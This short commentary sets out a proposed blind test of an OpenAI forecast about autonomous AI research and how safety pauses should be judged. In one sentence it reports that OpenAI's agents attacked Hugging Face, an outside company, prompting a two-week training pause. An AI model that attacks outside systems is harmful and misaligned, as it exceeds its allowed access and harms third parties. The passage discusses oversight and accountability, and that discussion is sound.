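An outside grader could set a test now. In March 2028, OpenAI would give the system a broad subject and a fixed computing budget for three months. Supervisors could stop it for safety reasons but could not choose its questions or repair its experiments. Independent researchers would then compare all its work, including failures, with that of OpenAI's staff, without knowing which was which. The forecast would have failed if they judged the system's work clearly worse or if people had needed to rescue it.

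The grader would also need a rule for pauses. In summer 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it will slow or stop again if the risks become unacceptable. If a long safety pause makes it miss its forecast date, the fair verdict would be "untested", as with the 1976 fusion plan that never got the funding it called for. But OpenAI should have to show when it paused and for how long, because otherwise it could use safety to excuse any delay.
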